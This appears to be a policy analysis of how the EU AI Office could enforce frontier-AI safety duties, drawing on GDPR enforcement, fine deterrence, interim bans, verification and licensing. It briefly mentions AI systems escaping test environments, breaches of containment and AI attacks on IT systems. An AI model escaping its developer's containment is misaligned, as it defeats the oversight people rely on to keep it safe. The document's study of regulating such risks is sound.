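Staffing is a smaller problem for the AI Office than it appears from the totals. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended. But there are only 5 to 15 companies to supervise, so the current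 safety team already has about three to eight people for each. People who can test a frontier model themselves are probably scarcer than staff in general.

### What is different about frontier AI

Zhou blames much of the GDPR's inconsistent and inefficient enforcement on its reliance on national authorities, and expects a central AI Office to do better. The Commission does not have to agree on a draft decision with dozens of other regulators, and a developer cannot choose its regulator by where it opens a subsidiary. But under the GDPR, national authorities also corrected each other's weak decisions. Berlin's authority secured the fairness finding against TikTok, and other authorities got the Irish regulator's fines increased. If the Commission is too lenient with a developer, no other authority can force it to reconsider.

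The Commission is also more exposed to political pressure than data protection authorities, which are independent by law. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. Most of the developers the AI Office supervises are also American.

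Having few companies to supervise lets officials follow each one continuously instead of waiting for complaints. By Kaplow's reasoning, it also favours an open-ended duty, because the work of writing a detailed rule is worthwhile only if the rule applies to many cases. But few cases also produce few decisions that other developers can learn from, so the meaning of "mitigate" may stay unclear for a long time unless the Commission explains it in some other way.

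Access to models could reduce the Commission's dependence on what developers tell it, because an evaluator can repeat a test and count the refusals differently. But even with access to the model, the Commission still needs records and witnesses to find out why a company stopped testing when it did, or whether its staff followed the rules for containing an experiment.

The most important difference between data protection and frontier AI is how much of the harm late enforcement can undo. If a company keeps customer data for too long, an order to delete it still helps five years later. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model but cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded. Some data protection harms are also irreversible, such as the spread of sexualised images, and many AI harms will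 be gradual. But for the gravest risks that Article 55 covers, a fine years later would do little except warn other companies.

### How much would the maximum fine deter?

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion releases a model without adequate safeguards. The AI Act's 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to €600 million. Under the assumptions used earlier for a large platform (a 50% chance of a fine, a 61% chance that it survives in court, eight years until payment and a discount rate of 8%), the expected penalty is about €99 million, less than two days' turnover.

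The Commission may do better than that, because it oversees few companies and can demand a guarantee during an appeal. If the maximum fine were certain and the developer paid it after three years, the expected penalty would be about €476 million.

The developer would compare this penalty with what it gains by leaving out the safeguards. If leaving them out lets it release the model a month earlier, and if the model adds a fifth to its turnover and half of that is profit, the gain is about €167 million. That is more than the first estimate of the penalty and much less than the second, so the certainty and speed of enforcement could decide whether the fine deters it. The gain would be larger if the first company to release a model kept the customers it won.

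These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to everyone else. A company that considers only its own profits has little reason to prevent €50 billion of damage if it expects to pay €600 million at most. An order delaying the release by two months could prevent the damage, and it would immediately cost this developer about €333 million in profit, more than three times the first estimate.

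### Putting developers on notice

The AI Office receives the safety framework of every signatory that has to follow the Code's safety chapter, and could reply in writing with what it expects. For example, it could tell a developer that monitoring is not enough for a model that can break into a company's network by itself, and that only vetted customers should have access. A developer that ignored this reply would find it very hard to deny negligence.

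The GDPR record supports this approach. The Berlin authority's first inspection put Deutsche Wohnen on notice in this way, and many websites changed their cookie banners after a ruling against a particular design. If the Office published its expectations without confidential details, other developers would be on notice too.

But the Office may be wrong, as the CNIL partly was about Amazon's warehouses, and developers may then spend money on safeguards that the law does not require. Developers may also assume that the Office approves of any part of a framework it does not mention. And a letter is weak evidence that a company was negligent before receiving it, so the Office would have to write early.

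### Escalation and interim measures

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year, because new models had gained dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its requests for information with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

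Evaluation is legally the most important of these steps, because the Commission cannot order a developer to mitigate a systemic risk without first evaluating the model. A company also has more reason to answer questions fully if it expects officials to test the model next.

Supporters of early action also argue that the Commission's first steps will shape what companies expect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which co-organised an earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Four months after the powers began, the Commission had sent questions but had not announced an evaluation.

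In an emergency, the Commission may have to restrict a model before finishing its investigation. Regulators have had some of their quickest successes by imposing or threatening such measures. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of Italy's ban, X gave up disputed training data during urgent court proceedings, and TikTok suspended its rewards programme within days of the Commission's threat.

An interim ban can also stop a harmless product. The Commission could limit the damage from a mistaken ban by giving it a short fixed term and stating what would end it. Italy's authority set OpenAI nine conditions for lifting its ban. A court may also suspend a ban if its legal basis is weak, which is a real risk because the AI Act does not mention interim measures for these models. A ban on sales in the EU would not affect a model that a developer uses only internally, and would have little effect on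 one that people have already downloaded.

### Binding commitments

Commitments let a developer propose safeguards that suit its own systems, and they give the Commission something definite to enforce. In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding 105 days after it opened proceedings.

A purely voluntary promise is much weaker than one made under the AI Act. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Had a developer made the same promise under the AI Act, the Commission could make it binding and reopen the case if the developer broke it.

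However, a settlement leaves the law unclear. X's undertaking over Grok in 2024 did not establish which training data the law allows, and the Irish regulator had to intervene again in 2026 over data from another source. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for its concerns along with the commitments.

### Checking what developers report

The signatories of the November letter also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

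Computing power is easier to check than evaluation results. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An official who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can tell whether the developer's figure is plausible. To verify evaluation results, officials would have to repeat at least a sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

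Two proposals would make the reports easier to compare:

- Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, recommends a standard template. It would state which version a developer tested, what access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out the model's capabilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered.
- Martino Lena proposes a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make judgements that science alone cannot settle. Developers would record each choice and the principles behind it, but could still choose as they liked.

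The template would show how OpenAI tested Astra, and the list could also require the company to explain why it counted refusals as successes. Both would create more documents. Waldman's criticism of data protection suggests that companies may perfect the documents without improving the product. The documents would be most useful if officials regularly checked them against the model.

The AI Office could use outside evaluators for some of this work, but few people are qualified. Christoph suggests a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such teams could see problems before release, but they might come to share the company's outlook, and each additional person with access to a model makes its weights harder to protect. Auditors may also be reluctant to displease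 a developer that chooses and pays them. Websites chose and paid the specialist vendors that supplied their cookie banners, and those vendors did not converge on lawful designs.

More verification may also conflict with voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

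The AI Office could similarly accept reports of near misses, such as an escape that caused no damage, and promise not to use a report as evidence against the company that sent it. It would still punish concealment and any serious harm. A careless developer might report a near miss mainly to protect itself. But researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident, so the present system already misses some reports.

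### Deadlines

From April 2027, data protection authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case. With a similar deadline, the Commission could not leave difficult allegations open indefinitely, as it has in the systemic-risk case against X. The AI Act's five-year limitation period does not prevent this, because the Commission can restart it by taking another investigative step. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later draft on the AI Office's procedures that lists six such steps.

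Deadlines do not guarantee good decisions. The EDPB had only weeks to prepare its opinion on AI models and delivered it on time, but left most questions to be decided case by case. A rushed authority may also skip a step and lose in court, and a company can delay its answers until time runs out. Setting a deadline for deciding whether to evaluate a model, and pausing the clock whenever the developer withholds information, would avoid some of these problems. Officials could make that decision within weeks of a serious incident, well before they could prove a breach.

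### Turning settled practice into rules

Schuett and colleagues' plan to begin with principles and move towards rules fits the GDPR record fairly well. Once regulators had established that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them, they could check a website in seconds. In frontier AI, the duty to report an escape from a test environment seems ready to become a specific rule. The AI Office already asks OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, and a fixed deadline for reporting each one would end the argument about which breaches are "serious".

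Legislators can also fix a rule too early. The 10^25 threshold was simple to apply, but it may soon cover hundreds of models far from the frontier. Rules based on current industry practice may favor the companies that established it. Reporting deadlines and record-keeping requirements are less risky to fix early than a particular safety test, which developers might learn to pass without making the model safer.

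### Would licensing work better?

Critics of open-ended duties can point to aviation. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the EU standard for large aircraft, which runs to 1,389 pages and sets the requirements a plane must meet before it may carry passengers. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Article 55 contains no comparable number, and a developer can release a model without anyone's approval.

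Under the present law, a developer can release its model while officials are still reading the report. A licensing law would make it wait, even if the regulator is slow. This is a strong argument for licensing where harm is irreversible, and political support for stricter controls is growing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

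But the aviation standard depends on long experience of how aircraft fail. Nobody can yet estimate with comparable precision how likely a new model is to escape its developer's control. Without such an estimate, a licensing official would have to decide whether the model was safe enough, which is the same open-ended question that Article 55 leaves to the developer. Licensing would therefore need at least the expertise that the AI Office now lacks. A licence to sell a model would also miss dangers during internal testing, unless developers needed permission earlier.

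### Do broad duties discourage useful work?

Some business leaders and scientists want less regulation. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and AI scientists, puts "Simplification over Suffocation" first among its five priorities. A developer that cannot tell what the AI Office will accept may delay a valuable model or keep it out of Europe. It may also test less if an accident during a test could lead to a fine. Broad duties also let officials choose whom to pursue, so a company may suspect that politics influenced the choice.

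The GDPR record partly supports these fears. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and some of their developers had probably done nothing wrong. Article 55 applies to much larger companies that can afford lawyers and safety teams, so this effect should be smaller, at least until many more models pass the threshold. The risk of arbitrary enforcement is harder to dismiss, because the Commission is the only enforcer and is exposed to political pressure. It would help if the Commission published its expectations and gave reasons for its decisions, because a developer could then show a court that the Commission had treated a competitor differently.

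Meanwhile, critics within the EU accuse the Commission of enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

### Does informal dialogue already work?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is a reasonable case for this, because a meeting can happen within days, engineers may speak more freely when they don't face a fine, and the Irish regulator obtained real changes from Meta through negotiation.

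But those changes came while Meta's training was on hold, and companies can reverse voluntary cooperation when it no longer suits them. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to allowing outside evaluators into the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that safety should not depend on a company's good faith. The EU also relies on more than dialogue when it defends the Act, and insists that the law is strong enough because companies face massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).
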